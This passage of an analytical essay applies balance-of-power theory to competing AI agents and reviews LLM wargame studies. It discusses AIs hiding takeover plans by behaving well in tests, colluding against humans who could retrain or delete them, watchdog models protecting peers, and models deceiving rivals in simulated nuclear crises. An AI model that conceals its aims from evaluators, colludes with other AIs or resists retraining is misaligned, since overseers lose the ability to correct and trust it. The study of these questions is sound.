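To stop an AI that tries to dominate, its rivals have to notice the threat, agree that it is serious and build up enough strength before the aggressor gets too far ahead. Suppose the aggressor starts with 10 units of power and its rivals have a combined 90, which stays constant. If the aggressor's power grows 20% a year, it will overtake all of them together in about twelve years. If its power doubles every month, it will do so in a little over three months. A coalition that needs four months to form would be in time in the first case but too late in the second.

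Hendrycks makes a similar argument in his textbook. He thinks one AI is more likely to dominate if its abilities surge suddenly, because it could then stop the others from improving in the same way. If progress is gradual, no AI may ever be far enough ahead to do this. He points out that getting smarter doesn't necessarily make dominance easier, because rivals get smarter too and can cooperate against any agent that seeks too much power. He also thinks a sudden lead wouldn't necessarily last, since simple things can defeat complex ones, as when pathogens kill people.

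An AI that has fallen behind could also catch up by copying the leader. Waltz's internal balancing includes adopting a leader's weapons, institutions and methods, but Kaufman and colleagues note that powerful groups inside a state often block reforms that would harm their interests. An AI may have no such groups to overcome. If B learned how A had improved its reasoning, B might adopt the same method within days, provided it had the hardware and its owners let it. Copying would make a discovery less useful for gaining dominance, but it would not reduce the advantage of controlling most of the world's chips.

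*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposite possibility, in which whoever develops superintelligence first uses that advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force. Kaufman and colleagues relate the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that new powers from the edge of the system, especially Russia and the United States, helped keep Europe balanced by repeatedly intervening against states that had grown too strong at its centre. Newly trained AIs might play the same part, but not if A could prevent their training.

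Rivals that fear falling behind might act before A is dominant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which is about states, warns that some leaders may turn to preventive action if a rival seems likely to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. It suggests that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. That conquest is also an example of bandwagoning, since Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital with the help of many thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala. His weapons might not have been enough if the Aztecs' neighbours had united against him.

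AIs can act early against a rival only if they detect its plans, and an AI preparing to seize power has good reason to hide them, perhaps by recognising its rivals' tests and behaving well in them. Even when all the AIs can see which one is gaining power, they may disagree about which is dangerous. Kaufman and colleagues point out that if several powers want dominance, an alliance against one may help another achieve it. If B fears C more than A, it might help A defeat C and then find that no remaining power is strong enough to stop A.

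### Would binding promises help the defenders or the aggressor?

If AIs could make unbreakable promises, defenders could solve much of their collective action problem. B could promise to act against A if at least four others made the same promise. This would be safe for B, because it would never have to fight alone. To prevent free-riding, the defenders could make the pact take effect only if everyone joined. But then a single holdout, or a single AI bribed by A, could prevent any defence.

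Promises that take effect automatically could also create what Christensen and Snyder call a chain gang. If an attack on any member commits all of them to retaliate within seconds, a false alarm or a reckless ally could start a war that none of the others wanted. Hendrycks warns of a "flash war", in which military AIs react to one another's reactions faster than people can intervene. A pact might reduce this risk by committing its members to defend a victim but not to counterattack.

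Binding promises could help A even more than they help its opponents. Wikisum's *The Origins of Alliances*, a summary of Walt's book, explains that balancing alliances are credible without special guarantees because each member joins to defend itself. A bandwagoner, however, needs assurance that the stronger partner won't turn on it once the others are gone. States can rarely give that assurance, which is one of the main reasons to balance instead. An AI that could bind itself to share its winnings and leave its partners alone afterwards would remove this reason.

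Napoleon illustrates what such an AI might achieve. The coalition that eventually defeated him had twice his forces, but Schweller thinks it would never have come together if he hadn't attacked his own allies and neutral countries. Russia, Prussia, Spain and Austria had all tried to bandwagon with him. He might have kept his enemies divided for much longer if he'd had a reputation for keeping his bargains, or a way to prove that he would.

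Being able to make credible promises may or may not help AIs restrain one that tries to dominate, depending on which promises they can make. A promise to defend a victim is easier to check than a dominant AI's promise about how it will behave over centuries in which nobody can punish it. Defenders would therefore benefit more if AIs could verify only short-term promises, but joining the strongest AI could become the safest choice if they could permanently fix one another's goals.

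### Could the winner absorb the losers?

Conquest helps an aggressor only if it can use what it takes. In the earlier example of five AIs with 20% of the world's computing power each, one of them, A, might conquer the others one by one. The table compares A's power with the total power of its remaining opponents, for different shares of each victim's power that A can add to its own.

| Share of each victim's power that A can use | After one conquest | After two | After three |
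|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 against 60 | 20 against 40 | 20 against 20 |
| Half | 30 against 60 | 40 against 40 | 50 against 20 |
| All | 40 against 60 | 60 against 40 | 80 against 20 |

If A can use everything it takes, the others must unite before its second conquest succeeds. If A can use none of it, the others still have an advantage after two conquests. Kaufman and colleagues argue more generally that the more effectively a state can turn conquests into power, the easier it is to overturn a balance of power.

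AIs might be unusually good at using what they capture. A conquering state has to repair factories and win over or coerce the population, which can take years. An AI that captured a data centre intact could start running copies of itself on the hardware almost at once. But the defenders could perhaps lock or destroy the hardware before losing it, which would move A toward the first row of the table. Remote shutdown switches on chips could therefore contribute to a balance of power, as long as A couldn't seize control of the switches too.

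Conquered people also rebel. Kaufman and colleagues note that attachment to a local identity makes an empire harder to hold together, and that rulers' ability to govern and communicate over long distances has limited empires. According to Oxford University Press, lasting dominance has also required some legitimacy and the avoidance of overstretch. An AI could retrain or delete the AIs it defeated and fill every post with copies of itself, though the copies might come to differ as they did different work. If it also no longer depended on people, it might face few of the pressures that broke up human empires. Even if history is a fair guide to whether AIs would resist a bid for dominance, it could then be a poor guide to how long dominance would last once achieved.

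AIs might also merge without fighting. Suppose two AIs, A and B, could train a joint successor that pursued both their goals. If they fought, A would have a 60% chance of winning everything and B a 40% chance, but the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. On average, fighting would be worth 48% of the original resources to A and 32% to B. Both would prefer a merger that devoted 60% of the undamaged resources to A's goals and 40% to B's. This assumes that both can verify the successor's goals and that they value resources roughly in proportion to the amount.

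States occasionally merge, but their governments and populations usually have strong reasons to stay separate. An AI that cared only about its goals might have no such reasons. One that identified with its weights, like some of Hao and Ho's models, might see merging as death. A series of mergers could produce one dominant AI without any act of aggression, so other AIs would have less warning and perhaps less reason to resist.

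### Is it safer to have many AIs?

Hendrycks compares the advantages of having one dominant AI with those of having many AIs with similar abilities. A single dominant AI would have no competitors, so it would not need to cut corners to stay ahead. But it would also be a single point of failure and would have little reason to cooperate with humans. With several AIs, humans could work with the more cooperative ones, and "watchdog AIs" could look for dangerous behaviour in the rest. He expects that having several AIs will be more likely if they become cheaper to develop.

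He also lists ways that having many AIs could go wrong. Competition might favour selfish ones, and their interactions might produce failures that nobody could predict by studying each AI alone. Power might be spread as unequally among them as wealth is among Americans, with a few AIs that have a slight edge determining most of what happens. The AIs might also collude and in effect become one.

The number of AIs therefore matters less than their independence. Suppose ten AIs guard against an aggressor, and each has a 10% chance of taking its side. If their choices are independent, the chance that more than half will join it is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten run on the same weights and always make the same choice, the chance is 10%, and it would still be 10% with a thousand copies. Models from different companies could also fail together if their developers used similar data and training methods.

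Copies that share a goal might resist an outside aggressor better than unrelated AIs would, because they have no reason to free-ride and could agree on which of them should act. But if the aggressor were one of the copies, the others might want the same things and help it instead of restraining it.

Hendrycks does not think collusion is inevitable. He expects it to be more likely when the AIs are few, have similar goals, can communicate freely, interact repeatedly, can see what the others did, and don't all need to take part. But an alliance against an aggressor needs almost the same conditions as a conspiracy against humans. If developers isolate AIs from one another to prevent a conspiracy, they also make it harder for the AIs to warn one another and organise a defence.

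### Would AIs balance against humans instead?

Balancing theories predict that actors will resist whatever threatens them most. By Walt's criteria, the greatest threat to an AI would often be the humans who can delete or retrain it, rather than another AI. An AI that cared about surviving or keeping its goals might therefore join an ambitious AI to balance against humans. As with alliances among states, this could replace the existing dominant power with a new one.

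*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers a world with several AIs whose abilities are as general as a person's. The AIs might compete with each other or collude against humans, and humans might try to play them off against one another. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that if even one AI does at least as well by confronting humans as by not confronting them, the only equilibrium involves some conflict. Each AI's choice would depend heavily on what the others did. Confrontation might no longer be worthwhile for one AI if nine others were sure to defend humans, but an AI that would not have dared to act alone might confront humans if the others were likely to join in.

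Playing AIs off against one another could also divide humans. The same paper notes that if one group promised an AI rewards for its loyalty, another might rush to capture or build its own AI out of fear. An AI could then offer its help to whichever side gave it the most, and wouldn't have to overpower humanity. The paper recommends agreements, verification and perhaps jointly monitored off-switches, so that no group gains by using an AI against another group.

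The attack on Hugging Face and Dawn Song's experiments, in which models protected their peers, give some reason to worry about collusion between AIs. The AIs in these cases were not balancing against an aggressor or trying to overthrow humans. But Song's result is a direct problem for using AIs as watchdogs, because a watchdog that hides another model's faults can be worse than none if people rely on it.

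Humans can make AI watchdogs more likely to act by rewarding them for it. In the volunteer's dilemma, ten AIs that each faced a cost of 0.2 had about a 17% chance of all doing nothing. If humans offset three-quarters of the cost, the chance would fall to about 4%. If the reward exceeded the whole cost, each AI would do best to act whatever it expected the others to do. Humans could also appoint a volunteer. If AIs reported to humans instead of to one another, warnings could spread without giving the AIs a private channel for conspiracy.

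All of this requires people to be able to check the reports and keep their promises, which makes it closer to policing than to a balance of power under anarchy. People must also stay strong enough to have something to offer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that agreements between humans and AIs depend on a balance of power that may not exist, and compares superintelligent AIs to an invasive species that competes for the place humans already occupy. If several AIs could each defeat humanity, they might restrain one another for their own reasons, but a balance among them would not necessarily protect anyone else. Austria, France and Spain, for example, formed an alliance in 1508 to divide the territory of Venice.

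## What have language models done in simulated conflicts?

Researchers can partly test whether AIs would attack, hold back or join the strongest side. Since 2024, several teams have put language models in charge of imaginary states and recorded their choices.

### Early wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, one model played all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model without further training on human feedback, which developers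 commonly use to make models more helpful and less harmful.

Those models are now several generations old, and later work suggests that their aggression depended heavily on the set-up. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They chose it as a hard case because its developer had done less to prevent harmful outputs. The countries it controlled averaged 6.37 on a scale that assigns 60 points to nuclear escalation and −2 to steps such as opening peace talks.

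Elbaum and Panter then added fewer than 50 words telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted. The average score fell by 57%, to 2.76, and the nuclear attacks stopped. Making the model's output less random lowered the score by up to 48%. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%, although the summary began with a warning that adversaries may find offensive capabilities threatening, which is the core of the security dilemma.

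Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if 50 words can more than halve a model's aggression, an operator could presumably increase it just as easily. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that nobody can yet verify whether a model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. Two states could therefore sign an arms control agreement without knowing how each other's AI advisers would act in a crisis.

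Models do not always choose the most aggressive options. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which the first-round options for the United States ranged from ordinary peacetime activities to military operations against China. The paper reports models choosing two security measures, a naval operation in the Taiwan Strait and exercises with allies. The instructor had rated both low to medium in severity.

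### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) modeled conflict as a repeated game between two agents. In each round, both agents chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Games without an attack stopped after ten rounds, but the agents were told only that the number of rounds was unknown.

Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them send public messages. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, making 80 games per version and 320 in all. The table gives the share of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

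| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known last round | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first round, before either agent could have provoked the other. In 27 of the 52, both agents attacked at the same time.

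Part of the increase with three agents comes from having one more agent that might attack. If each agent had chosen independently and been as aggressive as in the basic game, about 71% of the three-agent games would have ended in war. The actual figure was 81.3%, and most of the remaining difference comes from Sonnet, which never attacked a single opponent but sometimes attacked when it faced two. The wars also became more general, with more than one agent attacking in 51 of 65.

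Chupilkin thinks messages reduced war by letting agents signal restraint and build trust. Some agents did try to do this. GPT-5, for example, proposed that any agent that wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, so that nobody had to fear a surprise. But the whole difference between the two versions arose in the first round, when 33 games ended in war with messages and 51 without. No agent had read a message by then, because each message could be read only in the round after it was sent. The prospect of the other agent reading its messages seems to have been enough to make a model less likely to attack.

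Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private explanations by their main argument. In the basic game, about 51% concerned keeping up cooperation when the end of the game was unknown, and 28% concerned caution or striking first. With three agents, the second figure rose to 34%. These percentages mostly describe peaceful games, because a game with ten peaceful rounds produced 20 explanations, while one with a war in the first round produced two. In the basic game, about five in six explanations came from the 28 games without a war.

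### Did the models attack out of fear or greed?

In one three-agent game, GPT-5 reasoned that attacking would give it the best outcome if the others did nothing and would spare it the worst outcome if any of them attacked. The first reason is greed and the second is fear. Because the game gave GPT-5 both reasons, we can't tell from its attacks which one mattered.

Chupilkin calls his game a security dilemma, but his prompt ranks the outcomes differently from the Stag Hunt that Jervis used. The comparison below keeps the earlier values for the Stag Hunt and assigns the same four numbers to the outcomes in Chupilkin's order.

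| Outcome for A | Stag Hunt | Chupilkin's game |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| A attacks and B holds back | 3 | 4 |
| A and B both attack | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back and B attacks | 1 | 1 |

In Chupilkin's game, if only one round matters, A does better by attacking whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B attacks. A would therefore have a reason to attack even if it were certain B was harmless, which makes it greedy in the sense used here. In the Stag Hunt, A has a reason to attack only if it thinks B is more likely than not to attack. So the 65% war rate in Chupilkin's game cannot show that fear alone leads to attack.

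Fear may still have contributed, because the game can last more than one round. Suppose the payoffs add up and there is always an even chance of another round. A lasting peace is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, for a total of 6 points, compared with 4 for a surprise attack. A should now hold back if it is more than one-third sure that B will keep the peace, so enough suspicion of B could lead it to attack.

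The prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs accumulate over time, so either reading is reasonable. Sonnet seems to have treated them as cumulative, since it described attacking as giving up a stream of second-best outcomes for a single best one. Some of the difference between Sonnet and GPT-5 may therefore come from different readings of the rules.

The wars in games with a known last round are even weaker evidence of fear. Agents often justified them by reasoning backwards from that round. Attacking is the better move in round ten whatever the other agent does, so both will attack then. If peace will fail in round ten, there seems to be no reason to keep it in round nine, and so on back to the start. This reasoning would not start in a Stag Hunt, because an agent that expected the other to hold back in the last round would do best to hold back too.

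The backward reasoning doesn't necessarily work in Chupilkin's game either. If payoffs are added across rounds and an attack ends the game, two agents that hold back in round nine and attack in round ten get 3 + 2 = 5 points each, while attacking in round nine would earn at most 4. Agents could therefore keep the peace until the last round, but 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round and only one in the tenth. Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only strategy consistent with the backward reasoning. It may have matched the game to a well-known type of problem and given the standard answer without checking whether it applied.

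A better test would keep everything else the same and rank mutual restraint as the best outcome. If GPT-5 still attacked in nearly every game, fear would be a much better explanation than greed. Researchers could also ask each agent beforehand how likely the other was to attack. An agent that put the chance at 5% and attacked anyway would probably not be acting out of fear.

### Simulated nuclear crises

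*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a much richer setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They chose at the same time and learned each other's announcements and actions afterwards. Extreme actions had a small chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

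At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a slightly less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Their most accommodating action was to return to the starting position, which they chose about 7% of the time.

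| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |

The models often deceived one another. When Claude chose a low level of force, its action matched its announcement 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of the time it acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its rivals could see this pattern in the record but did not adjust to it. GPT-5.2 behaved cautiously in games without a deadline and often underestimated how far its opponents would go. When it faced defeat at a deadline, it escalated dramatically against rivals that had learned to expect restraint.

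Threats usually failed to deter. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, a category that included threats and displays as well as attacks. Claude sometimes recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, as in Jervis's spiral model. It de-escalated in one game for this reason, but in another it saw a dangerous spiral and still escalated, reasoning that backing down would encourage its rivals everywhere.

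### What do the nuclear games reveal about realism?

Payne thinks GPT-5.2's defeats in games without a deadline confirm Mearsheimer's prediction that rivals will exploit a restrained state. But the defeats aren't evidence against defensive realism. In Waltz's theory, sensible states still resist attack. GPT-5.2 kept holding back while it was losing territory, so Waltz would also expect it to lose.

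The rules of the game also favoured aggression. Territory moved toward whichever side escalated further, and one side's gain was the other's loss. Payne assigned one state the role of aggressor, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". With only two states, no others could unite against an aggressor, so the main reason for restraint in Waltz's theory was missing. A state could also lose by giving up territory, even if it had avoided a nuclear war. A model aiming to win therefore had good reason to escalate, and the results can't show whether the models would have sought dominance if their only goal had been security.

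Payne also sees a challenge to Waltz and Mearsheimer, whose theories lead us to expect states in similar positions to act alike. In one scenario about an alliance, how far the conflict escalated depended on which models were playing. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing ground.

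This is a fair objection to a theory that ignores differences between agents. Waltz can partly answer it, since he allows for foolish states. Mearsheimer assumes that states are rational, which leaves less room for passive ones. But with only 21 games, the alliance scenario supplies few examples.

Both Payne and Chupilkin found more aggression when the agents knew when the game would end. In the earlier model of a bid for dominance, a longer future made aggression more attractive because the dangers of restraint added up over time. In these games, a longer future could make peace more valuable because the agents had more of it to lose. Advanced agents might face both effects. An agent that expects to be shut down on Friday has little reason to build up power for the long term, but also little reason to protect its reputation. Payne adds that his deadlines were tied to particular scenarios,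 so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details.

### What do models advise about alliances?

Neither experiment gave agents a choice between resisting a powerful state and joining it. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for advice on that choice. Experts wrote 400 foreign policy scenarios, 100 of them about alliances, and the researchers varied the country names to produce more than 66,000 questions.

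Every alliance scenario offered balancing and one alternative, which was bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, maximising power in 33 and buck-passing in 31. All seven models recommended balancing most often, and at similar rates. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because balancing was always an option. A model that answered at random would recommend balancing half the time and each alternative at most about 18% of the time.

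For the five great powers that Jensen and colleagues examined separately, most models recommended maximising power less often than any other option. Qwen2 72B was the exception when it advised China, the United States or India. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended balancing less often and buck-passing more often than the other models did for China, Britain and Russia. Bandwagoning often came second or third.

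This looks more like defensive realism than offensive realism, but the wording of the options may explain the result. Jensen and colleagues defined maximising power as an aggressive attempt to upset the existing order, whereas balancing could be a marginal increase in a state's own strength. Models trained to avoid harm would probably prefer balancing even if they had no view about security. The models tested were also advising governments rather than deciding how to protect themselves.

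Jensen and colleagues also found that when the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended it more than half the time for the United States and Britain. No model recommended it that often for China, India or Russia. The results were mostly similar when the researchers used only scenarios shared by all five countries. The models were therefore responding partly to a country's name, whereas Waltz and Mearsheimer explain a state's behaviour mainly by its position.

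Model size also mattered. When a threat of force was also an option, Llama 3.1 8B recommended using force about 26 percentage points more often than a larger model from the same family. The seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current models.

### Can models gather power and then stop?

An experiment can distinguish offensive from defensive realism only if its agents can accumulate power and decide when they have enough. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this than the wargames do. The study placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated community with three factories. Each agent started with about eight units of resources and needed about one a day to survive. It could work, explore, share with others, attack them or do nothing.

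A successful attack removed the victim and gave its resources to the attacker. The chance of success depended on how much richer the attacker was. It was 50% if the two were equally rich and about 88% if the attacker had two more units. An agent could therefore become safer from attack by growing richer than its neighbours, but it did not have to keep growing richer once it had enough to live on.

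In separate runs, Zhang and colleagues instructed the agents to value or reject one of ten things, including power and security. Agents that valued power betrayed and deceived others more, and their communities stayed smaller. Across the runs, valuing power correlated at 0.87 with both betrayal and deception. The community collapsed quickly when the agents rejected security and became stable again when they valued it.

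The instructions don't cleanly separate the motives of security and power, so this doesn't show that agents seeking security are peaceful and agents seeking power are dangerous. The instruction for security described a good life as one in which family, community and society are protected. An agent that followed it would care about the safety of others, which none of Mearsheimer's states do. The instruction for power told agents that strength determines who is respected and who survives, which gave them a reason to fear for their survival as well as a reason to want power.

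The rules also made aggression unusually safe, because a failed attack had no effect. An agent could attack an equally rich neighbour with an even chance of gaining about a week's supplies and no risk of losing its own. The simulation therefore can't properly test Waltz's argument for restraint.

Valuing power produced conflict, but it also correlated positively with cooperation (0.67), perhaps because agents that wanted power needed partners. Zhang and colleagues quote a message in which one agent invites another to join it in a "guaranteed attack".

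*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) looks at inequality of power more directly. Four agents shared a resource for twelve rounds, and the rules gave some of them an advantage in when or how much they could take. The study found that cooperation was fragile and did not carry over from groups of equals to groups with unequal power. But the agents couldn't talk, punish one another or form coalitions, so the weak had no way to balance against the strong.

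Researchers could run a cleaner experiment based on the wall in the earlier example of two neighbours. They could tell some agents only to survive and others to gather as much power as possible, with heavy losses for failed attacks. Halfway through, they could give every agent permanent protection from attack while leaving it free to attack others. Restrained security seekers should stop gathering power before the change, security-driven expansionists should stop only after it, and greedy agents should never stop. To check that the agents weren't just following their instructions literally, they could also include agents whose goals mentioned neither survival nor power.

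### What carries over to advanced agents?

In most of these experiments, the models played states or their leaders, so they may have been predicting how such a leader would act. Payne described one of his leaders to the models as unpredictable, with an intuitive style and a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini played that leader, it described its own style as "intuitive with bravado" and called its unpredictability a tool, largely repeating Payne's description. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and that the differences between models remained. This is good evidence that the models weren't only following the descriptions, but they might still differ only in how they play a part.

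The results are therefore most relevant to AIs that advise governments, which would do much the same job as a model in a wargame. They are less relevant to an agent that acts to protect its own weights or goals. Shutdown experiments test such self-protection more directly, though they rarely involve a rival.

The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about strategy. Payne's models discussed credibility and windows of opportunity, and Chupilkin's named solution concepts from game theory. Chupilkin takes the match between his results and established theories as a sign that models respond to strategic incentives. But if a student who had read Mearsheimer acted like one of his great powers in a classroom exercise, we would not count that as independent support for his theory. Models may act out the theories they learned in training, including in real conflicts. That would make the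 theories more accurate as predictions without strengthening the arguments for them.

An unfamiliar game would be a better test, especially one in which a model that copied the textbook answer would do worse than one that worked out the incentives. Chupilkin's game with a known last round happens to come close to this, because the familiar argument for attacking may not apply to it.

Because small changes in wording can alter the results so much, comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the raw rates. Adding a third agent to Chupilkin's basic game raised the war rate for all four models, although they began from very different rates. This is more informative than the basic game's 65% war rate, which does not show how often language models would start wars in general. Even the comparison between versions comes from one set of prompts, with only 20 games for each model in each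 version.

Another problem is that the models may have had nothing at stake. When a state fell in Payne's simulation, the model playing it lost nothing that we know it cared about. A real agent might be more careful, because a failed attack could destroy it, or more aggressive, because it would have something to protect. The models may also have realised that the crises were fictional. That could have made them bolder, because nobody would get hurt, or better behaved, because researchers were watching. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked after deciding that its targets were simulated. This gives the first possibility some support, but it doesn't show how often the same thing happened in the wargames.

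The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because Sonnet and GPT-5 received the same prompt in the basic game, yet one never went to war and the other almost always did. So training, or at least how it led each model to understand the game, can matter as much as an agent's circumstances. Developers may be able to make agents that hold back where others would attack.

Developers would have to test a model's restraint in many different situations. Twenty peaceful games are not very strong evidence, since a model that went to war in 10% of games would have about a 12% chance of playing 20 without a war. The result can also depend heavily on the situation. Sonnet had no wars in 20 games of the basic version, but when Chupilkin told it how many rounds there would be, all 20 of those games ended in war.

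## When are spirals the main danger, and when failures of deterrence?

The wargames rarely revealed whether a model attacked out of fear or greed. The difference matters because a threat that restrains an ambitious AI agent may drive a frightened one into war. Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain current events, notes that most scholars think both spirals and failures of deterrence cause wars, but that research offers little guidance on when each is likely to dominate.

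### How would each type of agent respond?

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that analysts often recommend the wrong military policy because they overlook how a policy will affect the adversary's goals and its view of the defender's resolve. Those effects depend partly on why the adversary wants to expand. The table applies this point to the three types of agent, with entries inferred from the realists' arguments. The protector in the last column shields an agent from attack but does nothing to stop it from attacking others.

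| Type of agent | Reassurance | Threats | A reliable protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained security seeker | Relaxes and may disarm | Becomes more afraid and arms | Relaxes and may disarm |
| Security-driven expansionist | Changes little, because friendly intentions may not last | Waits while an attack looks hopeless, but becomes more afraid | Stops expanding |
| Greedy agent | Sees an opportunity and demands more | Holds back if it believes the threat and has enough to lose | Keeps expanding, at less risk |

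Suppose a security-driven expansionist and a greedy agent are each deciding whether to seize B's data centres. Each values its survival at 100 and has a 70% chance of surviving if it holds back and 80% if it attacks, because the extra power would make it safer. The greedy agent also gains 15 from having the data centres. Attacking is worth 80 to the expansionist and 95 to the greedy agent, while holding back is worth 70 to each, so under anarchy both attack.

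Now suppose a protector raises each agent's chance of surviving to 99% if it holds back and 94% if it attacks. The expansionist no longer attacks, because 99 is more than 94. The greedy agent still does, because the data centres bring its total for attacking to 109.

The protector could restrain this greedy agent by abandoning anyone who attacked. The agent would then compare 99 with 95 and hold back, although an agent that gained 20 from the data centres would still attack. Defending B as well would work better. Governments usually both protect and police people, but AI agents could get one without the other. For example, a company that promised to preserve a model's weights would protect the model without restraining it.

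The effect of threats also depends on how an agent sees itself. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, since it will take any concession as weakness. An aggressor that believes it is in the right may see the same threats as unprovoked. An AI that seized computers to finish an assigned task might see threats this way.

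The notes also warn against conceding resources that would let the other side take what it couldn't before, and computing power is one example. Conceding to a legitimate claim is less risky because it sets a narrower precedent. Letting an AI keep a backup of itself would therefore probably invite fewer demands than giving it a rival's chips.

### Why does offensive realism fit neither model?

Both of Jervis's models explain war by a mistake about how the other side will react. In Mearsheimer's theory, nobody has to be mistaken.

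Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* traces some spirals to a false belief that others give in to threats, and some to ignorance of what others care about. In 1950, for example, American forces advanced toward the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea. The United States did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away. Better information could prevent such a spiral. Van Evera calls these spirals blunders, to distinguish them from the tragic spirals that come from real competition for security.

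Two security-driven expansionists, A and B, would be in a tragic spiral. If A let B inspect its weights, B might learn that A wanted only safety, but it would also learn that A planned to get it by dominating B. Inspection would correct any misperception without ending the conflict, and might make it worse.

The deterrence model fits offensive realism somewhat better than the spiral model does, because an expansionist that wants to survive won't attack a rival that is too strong. But the aggressor in the deterrence model underestimates its opponents, whereas Mearsheimer's great powers may judge correctly that a rival is weak. And if an agent arms heavily enough to deter a rival, the rival has more reason to weaken it when it gets the chance. Firmness may therefore postpone the conflict without ending it. A lasting solution would have to change the agents' circumstances, for instance by making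 defence easier.

A conflict that looks tragic can also be a blunder. Jervis observed that leaders who believe war is inevitable may think striking first is the only way to limit the destruction. If two AIs learned from their training data that rivals under anarchy always end up fighting, each might attack first, even if defences were good enough to protect both. Correcting that belief would then prevent the war.

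### Should an agent be firm or restrained?

Usually A won't know what type of agent it faces. Suppose it thinks B is greedy with probability g and is otherwise a restrained security seeker. If A is firm with a security seeker, it starts a spiral and loses S. If it is soft with a greedy agent, it invites aggression and loses D. A's expected loss is (1 − g)S if it is firm and gD if it is soft, so it should be firm if g is greater than S/(S + D).

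| Loss from wrongly firm treatment (S) | Loss from wrongly soft treatment (D) | Firmness is better if g is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 20 | 980 | 2% |
| 980 | 980 | 50% |
| 980 | 80 | 92% |

A common argument for toughness is that a greedy AI could take over permanently. In the second row, this makes even a small chance that B is greedy reason enough for firmness, but only if mistaken firmness does little harm. If a spiral could lead to an equally irreversible war, S would also rise to 980, and A should be firm only if B was more likely than not to be greedy. In the last row, a spiral would be a catastrophe and A could later recover what it lost by being soft, so A should be soft unless B is almost certainly greedy.

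When both mistakes can lead to equally bad catastrophes, the size of the loss doesn't affect the choice between firmness and softness. Suppose firmness would provoke a security seeker into a ruinous war 10% of the time, and softness would let a greedy agent win everything 40% of the time. Firmness is then the better choice if the probability that the agent is greedy is above 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, however large the loss. An argument for firmness because AI takeover would be terrible, or for softness because war would be, is therefore incomplete without these probabilities.

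Agents that expand for the sake of security complicate the calculation. In a crisis, A should probably count them as greedy, since they too will exploit an opening. Counting them as greedy in long-term policy would be a mistake, because making them safe would stop them from expanding but would not stop a greedy agent.

A may have a third option, such as better backups and patched software, that protects it without threatening anyone. In the first row, if g is 20%, firmness and softness both have an expected loss of 16, so A should prefer any purely defensive policy with a smaller expected loss. Learning B's type for certain would also reduce the expected loss by 16. If S and D were both 980 and g was 50%, the reduction would be 490. Defence and inspection are therefore most valuable when the choice between firmness and softness is hardest.

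### Why fight when a deal would be better?

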